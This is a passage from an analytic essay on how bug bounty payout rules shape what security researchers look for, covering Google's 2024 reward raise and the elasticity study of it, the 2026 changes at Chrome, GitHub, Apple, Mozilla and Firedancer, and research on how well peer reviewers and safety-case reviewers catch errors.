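| Unrestricted access to files or a database | $13,337 | $50,000 |
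| Logic flaw exposing highly sensitive personal data | $5,000 | $31,337 |
| Logic flaw exposing other personal or confidential data | $5,000 | $13,337 |
| Logic flaw affecting other data or systems | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| XSS | $3,133.70 | $10,000 |

Before the change, every kind of logic flaw earned more than XSS. Afterwards, XSS earned twice as much as a logic flaw that exposed no personal or confidential data. This gave hunters less reason to study how the application worked, unless they expected to reach such data.

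Google sets rewards this way because it pays according to how much harm a flaw could do. According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, the reward panel starts from the most dangerous attack it can think of. In an earlier raise, Google (2012) similarly said it would probably pay more for XSS in Google Wallet, which handled payments, than in Google Art Project, where users had less to lose. Both raises encouraged hunters to attack valuable targets, which can also have shallow flaws.

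### How Wang and colleagues measured the response

Wang and colleagues had records of 957 bugs that 487 hunters reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They left out duplicates, reports that Google did not class as vulnerabilities, and bugs that hunters found through special grants or at live events.

For comparison, they used two other Google programs that did not get the July raise, one for open-source software and one for abuse of Google's products. If bugs had become easier to find everywhere, reports to those programs should have risen too.

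The simplest test compares the average number of bugs per month before and after the raise. Because reports might already have been growing, Wang and colleagues also fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after. A jump between the lines, or a steeper second line, would suggest that the raise had an effect. They also measured how the gap between the main program and the other two changed, then repeated the calculation as if one of the other two had received the raise instead. Because there were only three programs, they treated this last comparison as a visual check, not a formal test.

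To measure how strongly hunters responded, they calculated an elasticity:

elasticity = % change in bugs per month / % change in average reward per bug

If the average reward doubles and hunters report 20% more bugs, the elasticity is 0.2. An elasticity above 1 means the number of bugs reported grew by a larger percentage than the reward.

The calculation uses the rewards Google actually paid. Google paid an average of $7,417 for top-tier bugs before the change and $16,626 after it, an increase of 124%, although the highest advertised reward more than tripled. A drawback is that the average depends on which bugs hunters report. In the two comparison programs, the average reward rose by 76%, perhaps because hunters there happened to report more harmful bugs. Google (2025) reported that its abuse program paid out 40% more in 2024 than in 2023.

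### More top-tier bugs, from a very small base

Wang and colleagues measured a bug's value in three ways. Tier is the importance of the system that contains the bug, severity is Google's rating of how serious the attack is, and "high merit" is a label reviewers give to reports of exceptional quality. One bug can count under all three. The totals in the table are calculated from the monthly averages.

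| | Total in 18 months before | Total in 6 months after | Monthly average before | Monthly average after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier bugs | 6 | 20 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 |
| High-merit reports | 27 | 28 | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.34 |
| High or critical severity | 178 | 92 | 9.88 | 15.33 | 0.24 |

Top-tier bugs increased tenfold, but the elasticity of 7.24 is very uncertain because it depends on a count of only six bugs in the earlier 18 months. If hunters had reported 12 in that period, with the same rewards, the elasticity would have been about 3.2, and if they had reported three, about 15. Wang and colleagues drew 500 random samples from their data, recalculated the elasticity for each, and got a 95% interval of 2.20 to 32.44. Even 2.20 is a strong response, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

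For high-merit reports, the interval for the elasticity runs from 0.36 to 5.39, so their number may have grown by a smaller percentage than the rewards did. An earlier version of the paper gave an average of 5.66 such reports a month after the raise and an elasticity of 2.16. The two versions differ by only about six reports over six months, so labelling a few reports differently can change the estimate considerably.

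Severe bugs rose by 55%. With an elasticity of 0.24, this implies that the average reward for one more than tripled, so Google was spending about five times as much each month on severe bugs. If the raise caused the whole increase in bugs, each additional severe bug cost more than seven times the old average reward. The same calculation for top-tier bugs gives about $17,600 for each additional one. This is slightly more than the new average reward, because Google had been receiving so few top-tier bugs that paying more for those added little to its spending.

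The evidence from the trend lines is also strongest for top-tier bugs. In the earlier version of the paper, the monthly number of top-tier bugs jumped by about two when the rewards changed, which would rarely happen by chance. High-merit reports had no clear jump but rose more steeply afterwards, as we might expect if hunters need months to produce them. Severe bugs had no clear jump or change in slope.

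The total number of bugs rose by about 13 a month in that version, with an elasticity of about 0.2, but the trend-line tests couldn't confirm that the raise was responsible. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters were already finding nearly as many easy bugs as they could, and had more room to shift their efforts towards valuable ones. The numbers fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Google had offered the largest increases for the bugs that hunters had most neglected.

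### A few hunters did most of the work

A raise can bring in more bugs by changing what existing hunters do or by attracting new ones. Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had reported to the main program before the raise, from newcomers, who first did so afterwards.

After rewards rose in July 2024, veterans found fewer bugs overall, but the decline was no larger than in earlier periods. They also found more top-tier bugs and wrote more high-merit reports than before, so they seem to have moved their effort to better-paid work.

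Newcomers found more bugs in every valuable category. The number of people joining did not rise much, and most who joined never found a product bug. The increase came from a fairly small group of very productive newcomers. There were only 20 top-tier bugs in six months, so a handful of people could account for much of the change.

This makes sense given how other hunters describe their choices. Seven of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that a reward table was a poor guide to what they would earn, since their pay depended more on how many bugs they could find. One interviewee would consider the top rewards only when planning to commit to a program for a long time. A prize of $101,010 probably makes little difference to a beginner, but it could persuade a professional to spend months on Google's systems.

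Some of those professionals may have stopped searching other companies' software. Google benefits either way, but a bank's deep flaws may stay hidden longer if a skilled hunter leaves its program to work on Google's login system. Wang and colleagues knew of no study of how readily hunters move effort between programs. They also couldn't rule out effects from brokers who buy working attacks, often for far more than any bounty program pays.

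### What else changed in 2024?

Google began adjusting rewards for report quality on the same day it raised them, according to TechRadar. That adjustment alone could have led hunters to write better reports. Reviewers may also have used the high-merit label more often once money depended on quality. The increase in high-merit reports is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of larger rewards than the increase in top-tier bugs.

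The tiers also changed. The top column of the reward table used to cover applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account, and it now covers a set of top-tier domains and any flaw with global impact. If staff would have put some of the later bugs in a lower tier under the old definition, part of the tenfold increase comes from relabelling.

In October 2024 Google also moved its Cloud products, which supplied about 40% of the main program's bugs, into a separate program with similar rewards, and put more than 150 of them in the top two tiers. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without Cloud bugs, which left 500 bugs from 266 hunters. Total bugs no longer rose, but top-tier bugs and high-merit reports still did. The Cloud program can't explain those two increases, though it may explain the rise in the total. That rise might also be explained by a large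 grant that Google gave a small group of its best hunters in December, which drew them away from ordinary bounties.

Other Google programs had also raised their rewards that year, which could have drawn hunters away from the program in the study. According to Google, its program for mobile apps raised some rewards up to tenfold in April 2024. Across that program and the one for Android, submissions fell by 8% in 2024 while critical and high-severity flaws rose by 2%. The 2% rise is small after such a large increase in rewards, but the figures include Android itself, and hunters said its better security was their main difficulty.

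### Were the extra bugs deep?

The two measures that rose most, tier and merit, don't measure how deep the bugs were. Tier depends on where a bug is, so an XSS flaw that a hunter finds in ten minutes on a top-tier domain counts as a top-tier bug. Merit depends on the report, and a hunter can earn the label by explaining a simple flaw unusually well. The rediscovery rates for browsers showed that severity is also a poor guide to depth.

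Some indirect evidence suggests that many of the bugs took long searches. Hunters had found only six bugs in a year and a half in Google's most important systems, which are presumably its best protected. Explaining a flaw's root cause also requires understanding more of the system than just demonstrating an attack does. Wang and colleagues assume that top-tier bugs take more effort to find. But finding only six bugs could also mean that few hunters had tried, because the old rewards seemed too low for such well-defended targets.

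Google could get closer to an answer by checking whether its own staff and tools would have found these bugs anyway. Wang and colleagues call this a major open question, but they lacked the internal records needed to answer it. Even a count of logic and XSS flaws before and after the raise would help, especially since the new reward table made XSS relatively more attractive on some applications.

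Google aimed more directly at depth in 2024, when it raised the highest reward for a single flaw in its Chrome browser to $250,000, saying it wanted to encourage "deeper research". The largest payment that year was $100,115, for a way around a defence built into Chrome to block a whole class of memory errors. Defeating it probably took a good understanding of how the browser works. But this is one report out of 337, and Google's review does not compare the year's reports with those from before the change.

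### The increase did not last

Wang and colleagues follow the data to September 2025 in an appendix, and by then the numbers of top-tier bugs and high-merit reports in the main program had tapered off. They suggest that hunters had already found many of the bugs within reach in late 2024, so the rest were harder to find. If so, a company might need to keep raising its rewards to continue receiving such bugs, as the formula from Maillart and colleagues implies. The decline might also have come from hunters losing interest, or from Google fixing related flaws after each report.

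The total number of bugs and the number of newcomers who found at least one both kept growing. This could be a delayed effect of the raise, but AI tools were also becoming more capable and more common. Reports to the comparison programs also rose, partly because Google had added AI products to its abuse program, so these programs were no longer a good comparison. The best evidence that the raise worked therefore covers only the first six months after it.

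### Earlier comparisons of bounty size

Previous researchers mostly compared programs that paid different amounts, which is a weaker method than following one program through a raise. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, looked at about three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. According to iTnews' *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive*, Chrome paid roughly $580,000 in 501 rewards, or about $1,160 each, and Firefox paid roughly $570,000 in 190 rewards, or about $3,000 each. Softpedia reports 109 rewards for Firefox, which would make its average even higher. Yet Finifter and colleagues found that Chrome's program had identified more than three times as many bugs as Firefox's.

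The two browsers had different code and attracted different hunters, so comparing them doesn't show that lower rewards bring in more bugs. Firefox, for instance, had far more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to a difference in how the browsers were built.

Comparisons between companies have another problem. A company that expects hunters to find serious flaws may offer high rewards for that reason, so high rewards and many reports can go together even if the money has no effect. To address this, Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, applied instrumental variables to data from HackerOne, where Ng worked. This method relies on differences in rewards that arise for reasons unrelated to the number of reports. A version of the study held by Stanford University puts the median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that doubling the reward would bring in about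 10% to 20% more reports. This is close to the figure of 0.2 for all bugs at Google, so two different methods suggest that a general raise has a fairly small effect on the total.

HackerOne had also worked with researchers from MIT and Harvard on a model of the market for undisclosed flaws, described in its *The Wolves of Vuln Street*. According to eWEEK, they found that payments work mainly by removing flaws that are easy to find, and that paying people to build tools for finding whole classes of flaw had a greater effect. These findings match the original complaint about bounties, but they depend on the researchers' assumptions about hunters and attackers. Google's experience suggests that at least a few hunters will turn to more valuable targets if the reward is high enough.

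### What happens when programs pay less?

If higher rewards bring in more reports of valuable bugs, lower rewards should bring in fewer. Williams, writing for HackerOne, says that 73% of programs that reduced payouts received fewer valid reports and 50% received fewer critical ones. She doesn't say how many programs this covers, how much they reduced payouts, or what happened at programs that didn't change their rewards.

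The second figure is hardly evidence without that comparison. Most programs receive few critical reports, so the number rises and falls from year to year by chance. If it fell at half of all programs in a typical year, we would see the same 50% among those that had cut rewards even if the cuts made no difference. The 73% figure is more suggestive, but discoveries usually decline as a program gets older. A company might also cut its rewards because hunters have stopped finding much. HackerOne needs hunters to stay active on its platform, so it has a reason to discourage cuts.

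In 2026 Google cut its rewards for Chrome and raised them for Android, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Google said it was not trying to save money and expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. Comparing Chrome's reports before and after the cut would be a better test than HackerOne's survey of programs, but hunters were using AI tools more over the same period, which could also have changed the reports. The tools make the elasticities from 2024 less useful for setting rewards today, because a company may not need to offer $101,010 to get someone to search a top-tier system if an AI agent can do it overnight.

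## Which other payout rules change what hunters look for?

A program can make deep flaws more attractive without paying more for them. A hunter's expected pay per hour also depends on the chance of finding a flaw, the chance that the program accepts it, the chance that someone else has already reported it and the hours the search takes. In our shop example, the XSS search pays $34 an hour and the refund search $21, but several rules could make the refund search pay more per hour while its reward stays at $15,000.

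The evidence on all of these rules is weaker than the study of Google's 2024 raise. HackerOne has published comparisons relevant to two of them, choosing hunters and paying for time, but neither isolates the effect of the rule. For the others, we have only the companies' reasons and what we can infer from the formula.

### Paying less for what tools can find

Google has repeatedly changed its rewards for Chrome flaws. In August 2024, SecurityWeek reported rewards of $7,000 to $25,000 for baseline reports of memory errors. In April 2026, the base reward fell to $500, which Google multiplies according to factors such as how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. Hunters complained that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous level, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

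Google also ended its bonuses for hunters who showed that a flaw let them run code in the renderer, the part of Chrome that processes web pages. It argued that AI had made such demonstrations almost routine, according to *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO.

At the same time, Google raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. To earn it, a hunter must take over the Titan M2 security chip in a Pixel phone without the owner tapping anything, and keep control afterwards. Google said it was favouring flaws "more challenging for automated AI tooling to find" (Help Net Security, *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, 2026).

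Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) explains the change to the Chrome program. By March, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, and Google wanted outsiders to report flaws that its own tools were missing. Those tools had become very productive, and Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

Paying less for shallow flaws also works in our example. If the shop pays less than $317 for XSS, the refund search becomes the better choice. But this assumes the hunter stays. If other shops still pay $500, a hunter who is good at finding XSS can go there instead, and the shop gets neither kind of report.

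In October Google partly reversed the cut. It raised the base reward for memory errors to $2,000 and added rewards of up to $20,000 for escaping Chrome's sandbox (the barrier that contains parts of the browser) without relying on a memory error. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) also lists a flat $2,000 for medium-severity flaws of other kinds, if the report contains a fix or leads directly to one.

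Google hasn't published figures showing whether hunters changed what they looked for between April and October. But by October 16 it had awarded all four of the bonuses it was offering for a full chain of Chrome exploits, worth up to $250,000 each, so some people evidently still attempt very hard attacks. We don't know how many would have succeeded under the old payouts, and because Google limited the bonuses to four, a hunter halfway through such an attack may now have none to collect.

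A flaw's class is also an imperfect guide to its depth. Early in 2026, Google's AI agent found a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. It let a compromised renderer trick the browser into reading local files, which sounds like a logic flaw rather than a memory error. If so, it belongs to a class for which Google now pays outsiders up to $20,000, even though Google's own tool found this one. A company that prices flaws by how hard they are for AI to find will have to keep changing its prices as AI improves.

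Frequent changes to payout rates give hunters a reason to hold back reports until rates recover. Google reduced that incentive in October by applying its new rates to reports it had received after April 30 but had not yet evaluated.

### Keeping the best rewards for proven hunters

In July 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, cut its public rewards and set up a permanent, invitation-only VIP program with higher rewards and faster responses. The table combines the new rates and entry requirements from GitHub (2026) with the old rates from The Hacker News (2026). A hunter needs to meet only one of the requirements in the last column.

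| Severity | Public reward before | Public reward now | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000+ | $10,000 | $30,000+ | 1 |

The split changes the reward in the formula for only some hunters. GitHub describes its purpose as "You earn more by submitting better," but the VIP rates are about four times the public ones for low, medium and high severity and at least three times for critical. VIPs therefore have more reason to hunt at GitHub than elsewhere, but hardly any more reason to look for critical flaws over low-severity ones. They might still find deeper flaws, since people who return to the same system get to know it.

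A hunter can also qualify with seven low-severity findings, all of which might be shallow. The gap between the two payout tables can also reward hunters for delaying a report. A hunter with six low-severity findings who discovers a high-severity flaw would earn $5,000 by reporting it now. If the hunter finds one more low-severity flaw first and GitHub lets them in, the same report earns $20,000. Waiting pays better on average if the hunter has more than a one-in-four chance of becoming a VIP before somebody else reports the flaw, which stays open in the meantime. The risk may deter hunters, because GitHub didn't say in its announcement whether it invites everyone who qualifies. Under the previous rules, GitHub reviewed candidates only once a quarter.

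The statistic that best supports selection comes from HackerOne's report for the year to June 2024. "High-impact" programs, where more than 30% of valid reports were high or critical in severity, worked with 56 hunters on average, while the other programs worked with 97.

This is only a correlation. The high-impact programs also offered more systems to attack (an average of 60, compared with 34), and their 95th-percentile rewards were higher (an average of $3,300, compared with $2,000). Any of these differences could explain the severe reports.

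Chance could explain some of it too. Across the platform, 27% of valid reports were rated high or critical, so the 30% line is close to the average. If every report had the same 27% chance of such a rating, a program with 20 reports would have a 28% chance of finishing above the line, and one with 500 reports would have about a 6% chance. Programs with few hunters probably receive few reports, so we would expect them to be overrepresented in the high-impact group even if selecting hunters made no difference.

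HackerOne's live events, which bring together nearly 100 top hunters for about three weeks, offer similar evidence, with 34% of reports rated high or critical. But the events also offer new systems to attack, higher rewards and direct contact with the customer's staff, and a severe flaw isn't necessarily a deep one.

The Hacker News points out that GitHub's VIP program may also narrow the range of people who examine GitHub. That is a drawback because a few very productive newcomers contributed to the increase in valuable bugs after Google raised its payouts in 2024. At GitHub, a newcomer like that would get at most a third of the VIP rate for a first critical flaw.

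### Limits and charges on reports

In August 2026 Apple capped the number of reports a hunter can have open, after unvalidated AI findings flooded its review queue. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) mentions a concern that the cap could delay credible reports.

A cap mostly affects people who send many reports. Suppose the shop allows five open reports and takes a month to decide on each. A hunter with a script that finishes an XSS search in an hour could produce 20 reports in 40 hours, but would reach the cap after about ten hours. Any more XSS flaws would earn nothing that month. Someone who spends the same 40 hours a month on the refund system will have about one report a year and never reach the cap. The XSS hunter might use the other 30 hours to study refunds, or might spend them on another company's XSS flaws.

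GitHub limits newcomers instead. It now requires a minimum score for past accuracy on HackerOne, and hunters who fall short can send up to four reports at first. A newcomer whose reports are valid half the time has a 94% chance of at least one valid report in four, compared with 19% for one whose reports are valid one time in 20. So the limit separates careful hunters from careless ones, though HackerOne's general rules renew the four trial reports every 30 days, and a careless hunter could come back. A newcomer who is good at security but doesn't yet know what GitHub considers a flaw may also use up all four without a valid one.

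Hunters can get around limits like these by opening more accounts or putting several flaws in one report. HackerOne has made extra accounts harder to open by requiring hunters to verify their identities, according to Ng.

A charge for each report is harder to avoid. In October the team behind Firedancer, software that helps run the Solana blockchain, began asking hunters to destroy one SOL, a unit of its currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty. The hunter loses the SOL even if the report is a duplicate. Because nobody receives it, the team gains no income by rejecting good reports. Hunters who don't want a reward apparently don't have to pay.

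If c is the charge, the formula becomes

expected pay per hour = p × (a × (1 − d) × R − c) / h

In the shop example, a charge of about $100 would be enough to make the two searches pay the same, roughly $21 an hour. The charge is more than a third of what an XSS report is worth on average ($270 after allowing for rejections and duplicates), but less than 1% of the $11,400 a refund report is worth.

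The charge deters less spam when rewards are high. An AI-written report with a 1% chance of earning $500 is worth $5, so nobody would pay $100 to send it. With a 1% chance of earning $15,000, it is worth $150, and a spammer would still profit on average. The charge would have to rise with the reward, which would also keep out honest hunters who can't afford it.

Ng's article gives no figures on how Firedancer's reports have changed. Both a cap and a charge should cut the number of reports, but a drop alone wouldn't show that hunters had started looking for deeper flaws.

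### Splitting a fixed pot

Some companies have smart contracts reviewed in an audit contest, where many people examine the same code for a set period and share a fixed prize pool. Unlike an ordinary bounty, a contest can split the reward for a flaw among everyone who finds it.

Suppose a contest has a pot of $60,000 and its entrants find six flaws of equal severity. If the organizers divide the pot equally between flaws, each flaw is worth $10,000. The only person to find a flaw gets the full $10,000, while ten people who find the same flaw get $1,000 each.

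An ordinary bounty of $10,000 would give those ten people the same $1,000 on average, since one of them would get all of it. So equal sharing makes income steadier without making a rare flaw any more attractive. But it removes the race to report first, which may help people who search slowly and carefully.

The organizers could go further and shrink a flaw's share of the pot by 10% for each extra finder. If n people find a flaw, then

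weight of the flaw = 0.9^(n − 1)

and each finder gets 1/n of the money for that weight. Suppose ten people find each of five flaws and one person finds the sixth. The five common flaws have a weight of about 0.39 each and the sixth has a weight of 1. The sixth flaw now earns its finder about $20,400, while each finder of a common flaw gets about $790. The ratio has gone from 10 to 26.

This rule comes closer than the others to paying for depth, because it uses rediscovery as the measure and no one has to judge how hard a flaw was to find. But it has the same weakness as the rediscovery rate. A flaw may have only one finder because it is deep, or because everyone else was working on another part of the code. Paying for the second kind could still be worthwhile, since it spreads hunters across more of the code. One successful hunter at HackerOne's live events described picking an obscure target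 early, knowing that others wouldn't be looking at it.

The simplest way to cheat is to report the same flaw from two accounts. If ten people find a flaw and the reward is shared equally among reports, someone who reports it twice collects two shares out of eleven instead of one out of ten, a gain of 82%. A fixed pot can also overpay for trivial flaws, because if the code has no serious ones and the organizers still hand out the whole $60,000, the money goes to whoever found the minor ones.

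We would need to compare contests with different sharing rules, on similar code, to know whether any of this changes where people look. For now, the case for shrinking shares is based only on arithmetic.

### Paying for the search

A company can also pay testers for their time, as in a penetration test. Their pay then doesn't depend on whether they find a flaw, how large a reward it would earn, or whether someone else has already reported it. At $40 an hour, a tester earns as much from spending 80 hours on the refund system and finding nothing as from spending 80 hours finding XSS flaws.

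But the tester also earns as much by running a scanner and spending the rest of the time on something else. The company could guard against that by asking for proof of coverage, such as a written test for every rule in the refund system, or by planting some flaws and seeing how many the tester reports.

The evidence on paying for time is better than the evidence on limits or charges, but it is still indirect. HackerOne's comparison of penetration tests with bounties fits the idea that paying for time uncovers more design flaws, but the tests and bounties cover different systems. The OpenMRS experiment compared testers who followed a checklist with testers who explored the same software freely, so it tested instructions rather than pay. It is still relevant because a company that pays for time can give such instructions, which it mostly can't do when it pays for flaws.

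A company can also combine the two. The shop could give a hunter about $990 to spend 80 hours on the refund system and still pay $15,000 for a flaw. The search would then pay $34 an hour, the same as XSS. Raising the refund reward to $23,700 would have the same average cost, because an 11.4% chance of an extra $8,700 or so is worth about $990. But the hunter gets the grant for certain, which is better for someone who needs a steady income. The grant is riskier for the shop, because a dishonest hunter could take the $990 and do no work. So grants make most sense for people the company already trusts, and Google gives some to its best hunters.

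Paying for tools avoids part of this problem. Google's October changes brought back a $2,000 bonus for contributing a new kind of fuzzer to Chrome. It is added to the reward for each memory error the fuzzer finds, according to OKDIARIO. Google can run the fuzzer itself, so it doesn't have to rely on contributors' claims about how much they searched. This only helps with flaws that a fuzzer can detect, which usually don't include a mistake in a refund rule.

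### Refusing flaws that the company's own tools find

Mozilla changed the rules for Firefox in March 2026 because duplicates had increased and some hunters were racing its internal tools. It now reserves seven days for its own automated methods to find a flaw, according to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026). Similarly, if one of Google's fuzzers finds a flaw within 48 hours of a hunter's report, Google treats the flaw as already known and pays nothing, according to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*.

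In the formula, these rules raise the chance of a duplicate, mainly for flaws that tools find quickly. If the shop's own scanner caught 37% of the XSS flaws that hunters would otherwise have been first to report, the refund search would pay better than the XSS search. The shop wouldn't need to decide in advance which classes are shallow, since it could treat each flaw as shallow if the scanner found it.

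Hunters have to trust the company, however, because they can't see what its tools found or when. A company could in principle read a report and then point its scanner at the flaw. Hunters can exploit the waiting periods too. Flaws in Chrome code that is seven days old or less usually don't earn a reward, so someone who finds one on the second day may wait until the eighth to report it.

Google plans another change that will affect duplicates. It now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. From December 2026, its main program will automatically publish new reports that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Hunters and their AI tools could learn from the best examples, which should shorten some deep searches. But publication could also turn a method that was worth weeks of work into a known pattern, so a hunter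 with a reusable method would benefit from trying it on every other program before telling Google.

### Requiring proof

Several programs have also stopped paying for flaws that a hunter can't demonstrate. Mozilla requires a simple test case that its engineers can reproduce. Google pays less or nothing for a "theoretical" Chrome bug, where a hunter points to suspicious code without showing that it causes harm. GitHub tightened its rules in May 2026 after a sharp increase in reports that had no working demonstration or described attack scenarios that failed under scrutiny, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026).

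Google estimates that its new process for handling Chrome bug reports saves its developers hundreds of hours a month, though it admits that this is hard to measure. An engineer used to need five to 30 minutes, or sometimes longer, to triage a report. An automated system now runs the hunter's demonstration, works out which versions of Chrome the flaw affects and sends the report to the right team.

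A proof requirement adds hours only when a search succeeds. Suppose a demonstration takes one hour for an XSS flaw and 20 hours for a refund flaw. The XSS search then pays $30 an hour instead of $34, and the refund search pays $20.60 instead of $21.40. The deep search loses less because it so rarely finds a flaw to demonstrate. Chrome's rules ease the burden further by letting hunters report a flaw first and send a full exploit later, normally within six weeks, so that nobody else can claim the flaw in the meantime.

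Proof may also become a weaker filter as AI improves. The Hacker News argues that reliable exploits are still scarce, but Google dropped its renderer bonuses because AI could easily produce that kind of demonstration. A genuine demonstration can also be unimportant, as with the strange combinations of options that AI tools now try on curl.

Some design flaws are impossible for an outsider to demonstrate. For example, a company might keep all its customers' encryption keys on one server, which does no harm until somebody breaks in and gets every key. A hunter who works this out from the company's documentation has found a serious flaw, but has no attack to show unless they also find a way into the server. Under a strict proof rule, the chance that triage accepts the report is close to zero, and no reward is high enough to make up for that.

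Exclusion lists can have the same effect. According to a daily.dev summary of its May rules, GitHub treats some dangers, such as copying a malicious project onto one's own computer, as the user's responsibility. That is reasonable if users understand those dangers. If they don't, the list itself is wrong, and hunters have no financial reason to point that out.

Bounty programs can cover design flaws. Google's *Chrome Extensions Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover "any design or implementation issue" that substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of users' data. A hunter who reported the key server to a program with rules like these would have to explain in writing why the design is dangerous, and someone at the company would have to decide whether the explanation was right.

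## What do reviewers of written arguments find and miss?

A safety case is an argument, like the hunter's report about the key server, so a reviewer has to judge whether its reasons support its conclusion. Researchers have studied how well reviewers do this at medical journals and in safety engineering, and a program in psychology pays people for the errors they find.

Flaws in an argument can be local or structural. A local flaw is an error or omission in one place, such as a miscopied figure or a missing test. A structural flaw affects what the argument can establish, because the argument rests on a false assumption, leaves out a hazard or offers evidence that doesn't support the claim. For example, a safety case for an AI model might overlook that a thief could copy the model and run it without its filters.

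Some structural flaws are shallow and obvious to anyone who reads the argument carefully, while a reader may need the author's original data to find a local flaw.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 people who reviewed papers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. During the study, they sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method inserted.

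On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so a typical reviewer missed about 70% of the errors. But results varied widely between reviewers. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, so some reviewers probably found none or one while others found four or five.

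Reviewers most often caught biased randomization. A fair trial assigns patients to treatments by chance. If doctors can influence who gets which treatment, healthier patients may end up in one group, and the trial can't show that the treatment caused any better results in that group. This is a structural flaw by our definition, but medical reviewers know to look for it, so it is probably shallow for them.

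Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch most major errors, particularly errors about a study's context. A reader presumably needs knowledge from outside the paper to notice those, but can check a description of the randomization by reading the paper itself.

Adding reviewers helps much more with errors that many reviewers would notice than with errors that few would. Suppose half of all reviewers would notice biased randomization and 5% would notice a certain error of context. With three independent reviewers, a journal has an 88% chance of catching the first and a 14% chance of catching the second. For at least a 90% chance, it would need four reviewers for the first and 45 for the second.

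Reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper found more errors than those who didn't. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection identified the biased randomization, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding a serious error is a good reason to reject a paper, and a careful reader is also more likely to find one, so we can't tell how much of the difference each explains.

A reviewer who has found one fatal error may also see little point in listing eight more. If so, the averages understate what reviewers could have found. Paying for each error would give them a reason to continue, but the trial compared kinds of training and paid no group per error. Most reviewers work without any training or reward, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*.

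Another limitation of the trial, which matters for safety cases, is that the researchers could plant only errors they had thought of. The trial therefore couldn't measure how often reviewers miss problems that nobody has thought of.

### Training, checklists and doubt

Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers face-to-face training, gave another a package to study alone, and left a third untrained. Both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group soon afterwards, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing.

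Other studies had similar results. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, pooled ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, an earlier analysis of four trials with 616 reviewers, found no effect on the overall quality of reviews, though with a wide margin of error. It also reports that trained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on a paper, and untrained reviewers slightly less. A short course can't help reviewers much when they have so little time to look for a deep flaw.

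Checklists seem to help reviewers find missing details if the reviewers work through them. *Four Proposals* reports that reviewers in ordinary review identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in one set of medical trials. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test in which junior researchers used an online tool that led them through the items a trial report should contain. They judged the reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. They had also been trained, so the tool may not account for all of the difference. According to Cochrane, emails that only remind reviewers to check a list probably have little or no effect on how complete the published report is.

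This kind of checklist works because people already know what every trial report should contain. The OpenMRS testers had a similar advantage because they followed a security standard. A new kind of safety case may have no such list, or its list may omit an important hazard.

Reviewers also look more closely when they doubt the conclusion. In another experiment, reviewers received one of two versions of an invented paper. The methods were identical, but one version reported a positive result and the other reported no effect. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no effect. This is a reason to use critics who don't want the conclusion to be true, whether or not they are paid per flaw.

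### Fallacies in real safety cases

Engineers have written safety cases for decades, in fields such as nuclear power and air traffic control. In a 2006 study, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three of them:

- The first supported a plan to let aircraft in European airspace fly with less vertical distance between them.
- The second supported a store for radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, and claimed that the clay would stay stable enough for at least ten million years.
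- The third was a preliminary study of how to argue for the safety of European airspace as a whole.

Two members of the team read each case separately and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. They then agreed on which of their comments described real fallacies. For the two airspace cases, they reviewed only the diagrams of the argument. The table's numbers for fallacies found by both reviewers are calculated from the paper's totals.

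| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Different fallacies agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two reviewers eventually agreed on 45 fallacies, but only eight had been noticed by both. This is partly because of how the fallacies were counted. The vertical separation case used one faulty inference 15 times. Reviewer B marked it every time, while Reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. If we count the inference once, A found 12 different fallacies, B found four, and they had only one in common.

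Counting every instance, reviewer B found slightly more faulty inferences than reviewer A, but A found three times as many different ones. Greenwell and colleagues thought A's wider range might be due to greater experience with logic. A company that paid for every instance would reward B's persistence more than A's range, and paying only once for each faulty inference would favour A.

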